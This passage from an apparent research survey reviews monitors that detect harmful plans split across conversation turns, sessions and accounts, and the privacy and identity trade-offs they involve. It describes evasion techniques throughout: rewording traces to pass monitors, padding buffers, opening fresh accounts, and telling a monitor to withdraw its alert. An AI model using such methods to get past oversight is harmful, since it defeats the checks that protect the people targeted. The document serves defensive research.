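To test this, they had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful traces without seeing the goal. The monitor that scored the whole conversation flagged 40 of them, down from 42. This is reassuring for that monitor, but 34 of the 40 first flags fell on the user's messages, which were identical in both versions. The test is therefore weak evidence about monitors that score the agent's actions, where a leak would matter most. In another test, they hid the user's stated intent and then the agent's explanations of what it was doing. Recall on 50 harmful traces rose from 70% to 72% and then to 84%,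 so the monitor didn't depend on those explanations.

The benchmark also reproduced two effects that other researchers had found. Seeing the history improved detection on all nine models tested with both designs, and mixing in harmless requests lowered Gemma's recall by one to five points. The requests come from the collection on which researchers first found these effects, so the agreement mainly shows that Gemma's additions didn't remove the effects.

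In a final test, Gemma tried to disguise traces that a monitor had caught. For decomposition attacks, it could reword the agent's explanations but not the user's requests or the tool calls. It had five attempts per trace and was told after each failed attempt why the monitor had flagged it. It got 2 of 40 attacks past the monitor that scored the whole conversation, and 1 of 40 past the action monitor at the 10% limit. A real deceiver is in nearly the opposite position, because he chooses the requests but doesn't write the agent's explanations.

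Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed from the start to evade monitors. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials at a 1% false-positive rate. The agent itself is the adversary in those attacks, so they don't give a detection rate for deceived agents either. The validation makes it less likely that the monitors succeeded by recognising Gemma's writing, but it doesn't show how they would do against someone who adapts.

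### Waiting for the answer that completes the plan

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, did test a monitor against an attacker who adapts. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each answer after the model has written it but before the user receives it. It looks for the first answer that would give the user everything the harmful goal needs. If $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, including the answer waiting for approval, and $g$ is the harmful goal, the turn to block is

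$$c = \min\{\,t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\},$$

where Suff is 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$, and 0 otherwise.

A monitor needs to read the agent's answers as well as the user's questions, because the same question can lead to a vague overview or to the one detail the deceiver still lacks.

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry and cybersecurity conversations. An automated attacker spread each harmful goal over several questions and tried other approaches when the model refused or gave a useless answer. The researchers generated an equal number of harmless conversations that used the same technical vocabulary for safe purposes. These harmless conversations are harder to tell from attacks than ordinary ones, but they aren't matched controls, because the users don't want the same information as the attacker.

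TurnGate is built on Qwen3-4B, a small model. It learned first from examples that marked the turn at which to block, then from rewards for blocking at that turn and penalties for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

| Monitor | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
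| GPT-5.2, shown the same material | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, shown only the questions | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate and the GPT-5.2 monitor in the second row received the same material and blocked about the same share of harmless conversations, but TurnGate missed far fewer attacks. Its advantage must therefore come from its training rather than its input. But much of that advantage is specific to the subject it was trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity.

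When a live attacker had one round of five attempts against TurnGate, attacks succeeded 26% of the time. With five rounds, they succeeded nearly 68% of the time, which was still less often than against any other monitor tested. Each blocked attempt is a clue that someone is probing the service, but TurnGate can't use it because it evaluates each conversation separately.

TurnGate's target also suits some plans better than others. If the deceiver only wants information, the earlier pieces may be useless without the last one, so blocking that one may be enough. But an agent can do harm before the plan is complete. In the phishing trace, a monitor that waited for the step that completes the overall goal would act at message 67, long after the employees had lost their passwords. For agents, it makes more sense to check each tool call before it runs and to stop at the first harmful one.

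### Keeping the record apart from the verdict

Reading the whole history gets harder as the history grows. The harmful traces in Pramod and colleagues' main decomposition set average only about 30 messages, and *Classifier Context Rot* warns that monitors may miss dangerous actions in long transcripts more often than short tests suggest.

One remedy is to use separate model calls for reading and judging. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated agents that read a user's email and pay her debts. In the harmful versions, the agent broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting a forbidden payment into smaller ones. The monitors scored suspicion from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated harmful from harmless traces reasonably well when they were short. But in traces of more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the average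 scores for the two groups were almost the same.

Yang and colleagues then had one model write a neutral ledger of the relevant facts and another judge only the ledger. In the longest traces, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. The neutral wording also stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from refusing to assess the shorter traces with split payments. The model had refused all of them, apparently because it took the question as a request to help with money laundering.

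But the pattern can be hard to see in a neutral record. Three modest payments look unremarkable in a list, and the judging model sometimes gave them low scores. A ledger for the removals firm could have the same problem if it listed a locksmith, a van and a furniture advert without noting that all three were for a house the user had just asked about.

The comparison also gives the ledger an advantage. Yang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each kind of violation, telling the first model which facts to collect, but gave the ordinary monitor only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Deployers rarely know in advance which plan to look for.

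The quotation monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested is a fairer guide, because it had no such hint. One model call picks at least five passages that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and a second call scores the agent using only those passages and the user's first message. On Gemma this improved the timing of flags but barely changed the AUC. On Qwen3.6 the AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.96 for scoring the action directly. Separating selection from scoring may be worth the extra compute in long traces, but the evidence for short ones is mixed.

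### A cheap screen before a costly check

Running a careful monitor on every message takes too much compute for a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed to monitor for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's older system judged questions and answers separately. Attackers got around it by scattering a forbidden request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced that system with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new system cost 50% more to run.

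Putting a linear probe in front of the classifier reduces the computation needed. The probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's activations, the internal numbers the model already produces as it writes. It checks all traffic with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Because the probe's false alarms only trigger this second check, they use a little computing time and don't interrupt anyone.

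Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month. It flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth as much compute as running the conversation-reading classifier on all traffic. In roughly 1,700 hours of trying to break it, testers found one serious weakness.

Training the probe raised a problem much like the early flags on split plans. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training marks the opening as harmful in one and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to be half suspicious of a harmless question. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training error at each token $t$ by

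$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $z_t$ is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the last few tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can stay unsuspicious until the harm appears. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. A similar method might reduce early flags on decomposition attacks, but Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs on jailbreaks.

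The 0.05% is far below the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allowed, although one figure counts queries and the other counts whole conversations. The classifier's task is also easier in one respect, because few honest users need detailed instructions for such weapons, whereas many have ordinary reasons to need a locksmith.

A lightweight screen can also miss plans split into several steps, because the careful check runs only on what the screen flags. Suppose the screen flagged each step of a six-step plan 5.5% of the time, the same rate as for ordinary traffic, and independently of the other steps. It would then flag at least one step in only 29% of such plans ($1 - 0.945^6 \approx 0.29$). A screen for these decomposition attacks has to take earlier steps into account as well. Deployers who rent a model through a developer's service usually can't build a screen that probes the model's activations,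 because they don't have access to them.

Even a monitor that tracks the whole conversation depends on the deceiver staying in it. Sun and colleagues point out that TurnGate and the ledger monitor succeeded in tests where the monitor could read every exchange in which the user collected the answers, and a deceiver can split up those exchanges by opening a new session.

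## Linking separate conversations

A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. For example, if a burglar asks a removals firm when a house will be empty, then opens a new session to book a locksmith, the firm can still connect the two requests because they came from the same account.

The record usually has to be kept separately for each user. If the firm pooled all its customers' requests, every day it would find requests that together covered all the steps of a burglary, even though each came from a different household.

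The simplest approach is to keep every session in full, but people may use a service for years, and the monitor would have to reread everything each time they sent a message. A service can instead keep the most suspicious-looking messages, a written summary like the ledger Yang and colleagues used within one session, or a list of what the user has obtained. All three options discard material before anyone knows what the plan is.

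### The most suspicious messages

Brown and colleagues first measured how much a single prompt reveals to a monitor. They had a model split their own biology questions into sub-questions, and did the same with an older collection of questions that strong models answer freely. Llama Guard 3 barely distinguished the two sets of sub-questions (AUC 0.60). Retraining it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUC to 0.76. The same retraining gave an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreaks, which are easier to recognise individually.

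A monitor could look at each user's most recent requests together. This works when about half of them are harmful, but a deceiver can push the harmful ones out of view by making many other requests. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed a buffer that keeps each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. The retrained Llama Guard scores every prompt for harmfulness. When a new request arrives, a judging model reads the buffer, most harmful prompt first, and labels the user harmful or benign. The service refuses all further requests from anyone labelled harmful.

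The test used simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86 on users. With the retrained Llama Guard as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer seems to need a capable judge.

Harmless padding still weakens the defence, and false alarms rose for every judge as harmful users mixed in more of it. This may be because the scorer's AUC is 0.76, which means a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one about 24% of the time. Among 390 harmless prompts, about 94 would outrank a given harmful one on average, but the buffer holds only 30 prompts.

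The simulated users also differ from a deceiver with a single plan. The attacks used at most twelve requests on each question, so a user with 200 harmful prompts must have been working on many questions at once. Recognising someone who keeps asking about dangerous biology is easier than noticing that four errands are part of one plan. The burglar's requests look ordinary, so they might never enter the buffer.

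### Keeping everything

Some models can now read a million tokens at once, so a monitor could read the whole history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It has 26 attacks, each hidden among a few dozen sessions of ordinary work, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios imitate the pattern of an attack, for example with a long run of routine approvals that ends in one more request. Every scenario includes a written policy for the agent that defines what counts as a violation.

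Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios by reading each session alone, all the sessions in order, or a buffer of up to 50 entries ranked by how surprising they were. Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect by having Claude Opus 4.7 reword the user's messages in every session that the single-session judge had flagged, with up to six attempts per session. Opus had to leave web addresses, file paths and tool names unchanged, but it could present a step as authorised work.

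| What the judge reads | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge with the full history missed half of the reworded attacks, although the longest history filled less than 15% of its context window. It caught five of the twelve attacks that the single-session judge missed, but missed six that the single-session judge caught. This was apparently because a few odd sessions are easy to dismiss as noise in a long run of seemingly authorised work.

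Azarafrooz attributes the buffer's better results to leaving out harmless traffic. That explanation is doubtful, because each attack scenario has only 22 to 40 messages and the buffer has room for 50 entries. Unless the buffer splits messages into smaller pieces, it didn't need to drop any. The buffer also merges similar messages and puts the most surprising ones first, and the judge had different instructions when reading it. Any of these differences could explain the gain. Azarafrooz warns that with so few scenarios, the figures indicate only the direction of the effect. Every model involved was also a version of Claude.

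In some CSTM-Bench attacks, the deceiver adds a final session to tell the monitor that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill and ask it to withdraw its alert. The monitor cannot check this claim, so the benchmark counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack. Any record that preserves the user's own words lets a deceiver lie to the monitor as well as to the agent.

### A list of components

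Isak and Dressman designed Magnet to ignore the user's words and track what the user has obtained. It works as follows.

1. Experts break each attack they are worried about into the components it needs. For phishing, these might be a page that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for putting the page online.
2. A model reads the agent's side of each session and marks which components the session produced. The result is a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per component.
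3. Magnet joins all of a user's strings with a logical OR, so a digit in the joined string is 1 if it was 1 in any session. For strings $v_1, \ldots, v_n$, the joined string is $V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n$.
4. Magnet flags the user once $V$ contains a chosen fraction of the components of any listed attack.

Suppose the experts list five components for a burglary: a time when the house is empty, a locksmith, a van, a buyer for the contents, and a way to switch off the alarm. Magnet flags anyone who has three of them.

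| Session | What the burglar obtains | String |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A date when nobody will be home | 10000 |
| 2 | A van | 00100 |
| 3 | A larger van | 00100 |
| 4 | A locksmith | 01000 |
| Joined | | 11100 |

The burglar now has three of the five components, so Magnet flags him. The larger van changes nothing because that digit was already 1. An unrelated session would produce 00000 and leave the record unchanged, so adding unrelated sessions can't push out earlier evidence, as it can with a buffer.

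Suppose a family that is moving books a van (00100), arranges new locks (01000) and asks the agent to find a day when everyone is out so that the removers can work (10000). Their joined string is also 11100. If they then advertise an old sofa, it becomes 11110, which has one more component than the burglar's string. Raising the threshold to four would therefore flag the family but not the burglar.

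The strings don't record whose house it is. The experts could narrow a component to "a locksmith for an address that isn't the user's own", which would give the burglar a 1 and the family a 0. But then somebody has to find out where the user lives, which the agent's outputs may not show.

### How the detectors compared

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases, using Gemini 3.5 Flash for all three. The first judged each session separately. The second, which they call "compression", is actually another buffer. It keeps the 20 messages closest in meaning to descriptions of the listed attacks. The harmless cases were real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and failed attacks.

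| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 61.0% | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compressed history | 81.8% | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | 84.0% | about 95% | 75.0% |

Magnet's precision in the table was calculated from its F1 and recall. All the percentages fit a test set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless cases. If the set was that size, the single-session detector caught 75 attacks with 3 false alarms, compressed history caught 121 with 7, and Magnet caught 126 with 6. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any record across sessions. Magnet caught five more attacks than compressed history and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be chance.

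The high precision also depends on half of the test cases being harmful. At the same error rates, if 100 of a service's 10,000 users were deceivers, fewer than one in five of Magnet's flags would be correct. Even that may be optimistic, because few ordinary chats produce both a page that captures passwords and an email linking to it, and the test included no honest web developers who had built similar things for good reasons.

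Isak and Dressman expected padding with harmless sessions to make compressed history less effective, but it barely changed the F1 score of any detector. Brown and colleagues found that padding did weaken their buffer. The harmless prompts in their tests were also about hazardous biology, whereas ordinary chat looks nothing like phishing, so it probably doesn't take up any of the 20 places.

Copies of an attack session do compete for them. Isak and Dressman repeated one session's messages up to 25 times in each of 100 attacks:

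| Copies of the session | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Compressed history did better than Magnet at 15 copies and much worse at 20 and 25. Magnet's recall was lower in every test with duplicates, which is odd because a duplicate can't turn a 1 back into a 0. The model may have marked the same session differently on different runs. If so, components marked by mistake are also a concern, because they stay on the user's record.

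### Attacks nobody has listed

Magnet can't detect an attack until an expert has written down its components. Isak and Dressman compare this to signature-based detection, in which antivirus software recognises files that somebody has already analysed. Their test covered phishing and incendiary weapons, which were both on the experts' list, so the 75% recall doesn't show how well Magnet would detect a plan the experts hadn't thought of. Compressed history has a similar limitation because it ranks messages by their resemblance to the same listed attacks.

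Isak and Dressman suggest that software could propose new attacks for the list. A longer list would also make honest users more likely to match an attack on it.

Even when an attack is listed, a deceiver can stay under the threshold by getting some components elsewhere. Jones and colleagues showed that a strong model and a weak one together can achieve what neither can alone. Each developer keeps records only of its own service, so if the burglar finds his van through another company's assistant, Magnet counts two components instead of three.

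### Intent or capability

Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor should track capability (what the user can now do) separately from intent. A monitor has to infer intent from prompts, and a deceiver can write any prompt he likes, so one good cover story can defeat a detector that relies on intent. A session's output is harder to disguise, because a page that steals passwords has to collect them whatever the user called it.

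Azarafrooz argues for reading the prompts, because they reveal a plan before anything has happened. If a user asks an agent to summarise a configuration file and send the summary to an outside address, the request itself describes the theft. Azarafrooz also makes a mathematical argument. Let $G$ be the attacker's goal, $P$ the prompts, $E$ what the agent does and $L$ the resulting logs. If each depends only on the one before it, then

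$$I(G;P) \ge I(G;E) \ge I(G;L),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. No later record can then contain more information about the goal than the prompts do.

The inequality is correct, but the assumption behind it often fails. When the removals firm's agent looks up the burglar's address, the customer record may show that someone else lives there, which is evidence about his goal that didn't come from his prompt. The inequality also concerns how much information the prompts contain, and a monitor may be unable to extract that information from text written by a liar. In Azarafrooz's own experiment, the reworded attacks kept every web address, file path and tool name, but the judge with the full history caught 13 of them instead of 23.

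This supports Isak and Dressman's view that wording is a weak basis for detection. But nobody has run Magnet on the reworded attacks, so it might not do better. Capability also doesn't distinguish the burglar from the family. In the denial-of-service case that Talos found, the operator's complaints about Android televisions were the best evidence of what the tool was for, and Magnet would have ignored them.

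Isak and Dressman recommend keeping intent as a separate signal so that a deployer can adjust each signal. For the removals firm, a string of 11100 could be a reason to verify what the customer has said about the house.

### Linking requests without an account

A deceiver can also open several accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that this takes money and effort and may look unusual, but some services can't link the accounts. Two designs are meant to link requests by their content.

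Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe a monitor that uses no identities. For every request it stores two vectors, which are lists of numbers representing the text, along with the verdict it reached. One vector represents the literal meaning. If a new request nearly repeats an old one, TwinGate gives it the same verdict, which protects the many people who ask common questions. Otherwise it uses the other vector, from an encoder trained to put the pieces of one harmful goal close together even when they have no topic in common. It blocks request $t$ if any earlier request is close enough:

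$$\max_{j<t}\; z_t \cdot z_j > \tau,$$

where $z_t$ is the request's vector and $\tau$ is the threshold. During training, pieces of the same harmful goal attract one another, while harmless requests only push harmful ones away. If harmless requests attracted one another as well, ordinary topics would form tight clusters and people asking about the same subject would look like accomplices.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals it hadn't seen in training. It wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually had one or two answers by then. TwinGate can handle about 1,700 requests a second, and at that volume a false-positive rate of 0.2% would block about three harmless requests a second.

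TwinGate doesn't track who sends each request, so it can't distinguish between one person collecting all the pieces of a plan and several strangers who each want one piece. If a burglar asks about empty houses and a family then books a locksmith, TwinGate may block the family. The harmless requests in its tests weren't matched to the harmful ones, so the tests would hardly have shown this problem.

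*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), whose team includes several researchers behind the buffer defence, describes a monitor that groups similar transcripts from different accounts as they arrive. It sends only the rare suspicious group to a language model, which reads the transcripts together. The monitor caught more distributed attacks than a comparable monitor without memory, caught them earlier, and added almost no delay to most traffic. It also caught attackers who were developing a jailbreak over several accounts. Attackers who work hard to disguise their tasks can still partly succeed.

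Sun and colleagues gave adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor a harder test in the study of 91 harmful tasks. Both blocked virtually nothing when held to tight limits on false alarms, including among matched controls.

### The cost to privacy

These monitors keep very different amounts of information about people:

| Monitor | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Buffer defence | The text of up to 30 prompts per user |
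| CSTM-Bench buffer | Up to 50 entries from the messages sent to an agent |
| Magnet | One digit per listed component for each user |
| TwinGate | Two vectors and a verdict per request, with no user attached |
| Clustering across accounts | Enough of each transcript to group it and read it again |

A buffer of suspicious messages could be the most sensitive of these records. For an honest user, the 30 most suspicious-looking prompts may include questions about an overdose or a violent partner. Magnet keeps far less, but each digit still records a degree of suspicion about a user. Anyone reviewing or disputing a flag would need to see the sessions behind it, so the service would probably have to keep those too. Collecting this information in one place also makes it worth stealing.

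Linking sessions more reliably requires knowing more about who people are. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers might one day verify customers' identities as banks do. Sun and colleagues note that strong checks reduce users' privacy and access.

Deleting old records reduces the harm to privacy, but it helps deceivers who spread their requests over a long time. In the TwinGate tests, one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held about 6 million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second. When the store fills up, TwinGate merges similar requests and deletes those that have gone longest without a match. The researchers tested this by spacing the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible. Detection still worked well when the store had room for a quarter of the traffic, but it began to suffer at 15% and was much worse at 10%.

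Another reason honest users need deletion is that a Magnet string never loses a digit, so even they keep accumulating components. Suppose an honest user has a 10% chance each year of asking for each of the five burglary components, independently of the others. Then 0.9% of such users have at least three components after one year, and 33% do after five years.

If each digit expired after a year, the share would stay at about 0.9%. A burglar who needs a particular house to be empty on a particular night can't wait for his digits to expire, but somebody developing a weapon might wait.

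## What monitoring requests cannot reveal

Suppose the burglar sends each request from a new account, and the removals firm can't connect the accounts. Sun and colleagues proved a limit on what any monitor can achieve in this situation. The limit comes from missing information, so a larger model or a better prompt doesn't remove it.

### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose three new accounts ask for pieces A, B and C of a harmful task, and nobody else asks for any of them. The accounts could belong to one person, who puts the answers together on his own computer, or to three strangers who each wanted one piece. If the wording, timing and account details are identical in both cases, monitoring the requests cannot distinguish them.

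A monitor must treat the two worlds alike. With its random choices fixed, it makes the same decision on the first request in both worlds because the request is the same. The second request then arrives with the same history, so the monitor again makes the same decision, and the same holds for the third. If it allows all three, the harmful task succeeds only in the world with the attacker. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in that world but turns away an innocent stranger in the other.

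The proof also covers anything the service computes from the requests, such as a classifier's score, the model's activations or a draft of the answer, because the same input gives the same result. Checking the draft can stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, but it can't reveal who will combine the answers. The proof doesn't cover identity checks or records of what happened afterwards, because they add information that isn't in the requests.

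The two possibilities needn't be equally likely, though. If three accounts ask about the same house, the address links their requests, and coincidence is a poor explanation. The link can still be innocent, since a couple moving house might also book from two accounts. General-purpose code has no address to link it to other requests, so the limit matters most for plans whose pieces could belong to anybody.

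### How much protection blocking can buy

A service that can't identify the attacker's requests can still block some requests for the same things and accept that it will refuse honest users. Sun and colleagues worked out the best possible result under these assumptions:

- The attacker fixes the plan in advance and makes one attempt at each step.
- The listed steps are the only way to achieve the harmful goal, and each request counts towards only one step of one task.
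- Among all the requests for a step, each is equally likely to be the attacker's, whatever else the service can see.
- The defender knows which step of each task has the fewest matched controls, and can recognise every request for it.

Let $d_h$ be the number of matched controls for the step of task $h$ that is cheapest to block, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers over all tasks. Let $B$ be the number of matched controls that the defender blocks on average during one attack campaign. The lowest achievable attack success rate, measured on whichever task the defence protects least, is

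$$\text{ASR}^* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

To stop a task, the defender must block the attacker's request for at least one of its steps. The defender can't distinguish that request from the step's matched controls, so blocking it with probability $p$ means blocking each control with probability $p$ too. Even at the step with the fewest matched controls, this blocks $d_h \times p$ honest requests on average, and these losses add up across tasks.

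Suppose that, in each of two tasks, the step with the fewest matched controls has 3 and 2 of them respectively, so $D = 5$. If the defender is willing to block one harmless request on average, attacks still succeed $1 - 1/5 = 80\%$ of the time. The defender achieves this with a single random draw that has a one-fifth chance of blocking every request for both steps, including all five harmless ones, and otherwise blocks nothing. With separate draws, each task would still succeed 80% of the time, but an attacker who needed only one of them to succeed would do so 96% of the time ($1 - 0.2^2$).

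Sun and colleagues' full set of tasks has 11,393 matched controls and a $D$ of 1,998. Blocking 1% of the controls means refusing about 114 honest requests, which leaves attack success at $1 - 114/1{,}998$, or about 94%. Stopping every attack would mean refusing 1,998 honest requests, or 17.5% of the controls. More traffic doesn't help, because ten times as many honest requests for every step would multiply both $D$ and the number of controls by ten.

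The defender still has some options under these assumptions. When tasks share steps, blocking one step can disrupt several tasks, and Sun and colleagues calculate that the 17.5% would fall to 13.4% if 80% of the steps were shared. If no honest user ever wants a particular step, the service can block it without inconveniencing honest users.

### When honest users come back

The theorem depends most on the assumption that nothing the service can see distinguishes the attacker's request from the others. Sometimes an account's history does distinguish them. Suppose the same honest customers repeatedly request a step from accounts the service recognises, while the attacker always uses a new account. The service can then choose one step of each task, refuse the first request for it from any unfamiliar account, and allow requests from familiar ones.

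In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tried, this rule stopped every attack while blocking only about 0.8% of the matched controls, or roughly one honest request for each of the 91 tasks, because each group of regular customers encounters the rule only once. When every honest user also arrived from a new account, the share of controls blocked rose back to 17.5%. They also tried 800 random arrangements between these two, allowing at most 1% of controls to be blocked. The median attack success rate was 80%, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 36% and 91%, so how well the rule works depends heavily on who the honest customers are.

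A company whose programmers use a coding agent every day is close to the favourable case, but the removals firm isn't, because most families rarely move house and would be new customers. Sun and colleagues also show that the favourable case disappears when the attacker makes repeated attempts.

### Tests on 91 tasks

To test real defences, Sun and colleagues generated programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran the code only in a sandbox. Of the 491 tasks they screened, 262 met their conditions, and 91 of those had at least ten matched controls for every step. To count as a matched control, a request had to produce code that passed the same tests as the attack step's code. In each replay, the researchers kept the text and order of the requests fixed and changed only which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker.

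They compared ten policies, consisting of eight defences, a baseline with no defence, and a privileged policy that knew exactly which step each request supplied. The final tests used 21 of the 91 tasks, with the others reserved for training and tuning, plus 23 tasks of kinds that the defences had never encountered. An acceptable policy could block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of unrelated requests. These are results for six of the ten, with one attempt per step:

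| Policy | Attack success | Controls blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Controls blocked, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model, current request only | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Judge with a running summary of the history | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with the history and a list of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
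| Matching requests to known steps | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of steps, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

None of the ten policies stopped attacks within the limits. On the main tasks, the best policy that stayed within them let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On unfamiliar tasks, the same policy cut attack success to 2.5%, but it also refused nearly two thirds of the honest users who wanted the same code.

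The privileged policy shows why recognising the steps isn't enough. When it keeps one record for all users, it stops every attack but also treats unrelated users as accomplices. If each account has a separate record, it refuses nobody, and every attack from fresh accounts succeeds. Sun and colleagues also considered a hypothetical policy that knows who receives each answer, which would stop every attack without any false blocks.

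Real monitors were good at recognising the steps. Five of the eight scores examined separated relevant requests from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. The scores were close to chance at separating attack requests from matched controls once the researchers deleted the same 162-character opening from every control, left over from how they had generated the controls. Before that, several scores had seemed to separate the two almost perfectly.

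The figures for individual defences are less reliable than the theorem. The four defences that used a language model as judge relied on a small model, with 2 billion parameters, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. In 2,488 of the 2,491 test controls, that excerpt ended before the actual request began. Stronger judges that read everything would probably do better. The experiment also rests on the assumption that attackers' requests look like everyone else's, and there is no public data on how far this is true of real attackers' requests.

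The 1% limit is also debatable. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, only 0.061% of harmless requests were matched controls. Refusing a quarter of them would affect about one harmless request in 6,500, which a service might accept in order to stop every attack. Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic lowers any defence's refusal rate without helping the people it refuses. The refusals might still be justified for the most serious harms, but a real service would need a far longer list of tasks and wouldn't know the exact steps.

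### Verified identity and the cost of new accounts

The requests don't contain the missing information, so a service has to get it elsewhere or limit what people can do with the answers. It could, for example, find out who is asking, which would let monitors that link a user's sessions work again.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to the person behind it, so that other services can see when several agents belong to the same person. Schemes like this are hard to scale and usually rely on government documents, or on a phone or card number that required an identity check.

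Anthropic already asks some users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*. It doesn't accept photocopies, student cards or digital licences. The vendor Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and doesn't train models on it. TechRadar reported in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* that some users still worried about storage and other uses of their documents. Their worry is reasonable, because a verified account can connect a legal name to years of private questions.

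Even a verified account may be used by more than one person. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in China who forward many customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. A monitor that treated such an account as one user would combine requests from unrelated customers.

A service can also make new accounts expensive, and Brown and colleagues recommend more friction for disposable identities in particular. In Sun and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar tasks, attacks that met no defence used about 3.5 new identities on average. A hypothetical $20 fee per account would therefore add about $70 to an attack. That fee wouldn't deter anyone planning a serious theft, but it might keep out a student in a poor country.

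Waiting periods are harder to get around with money. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese news article from June 2026, reports that OpenAI allows one identity document to verify only one developer organisation every 90 days. Someone who needed four verified organisations would have to find four documents or wait 270 days. An honest developer starting a second company would also have to wait.

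### Permission for a named target

A service can also require permission from whoever is responsible for the target of the work. If an AI agent books a locksmith only after the letting agent for that address has agreed, a burglar gains nothing by opening more accounts, and the service doesn't have to work out who is combining the answers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that wider access to its cyber models requires stronger confidence about who is using them, which systems those users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals, and the most permissive model requires stronger verification. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* doesn't authorise work on systems that users neither own nor have explicit permission to test, and it forbids resale.

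Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires an in-house team that wants to run penetration tests to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This confirmation is a promise about how the team works, and it doesn't give the agent a permission it could check for a particular system.

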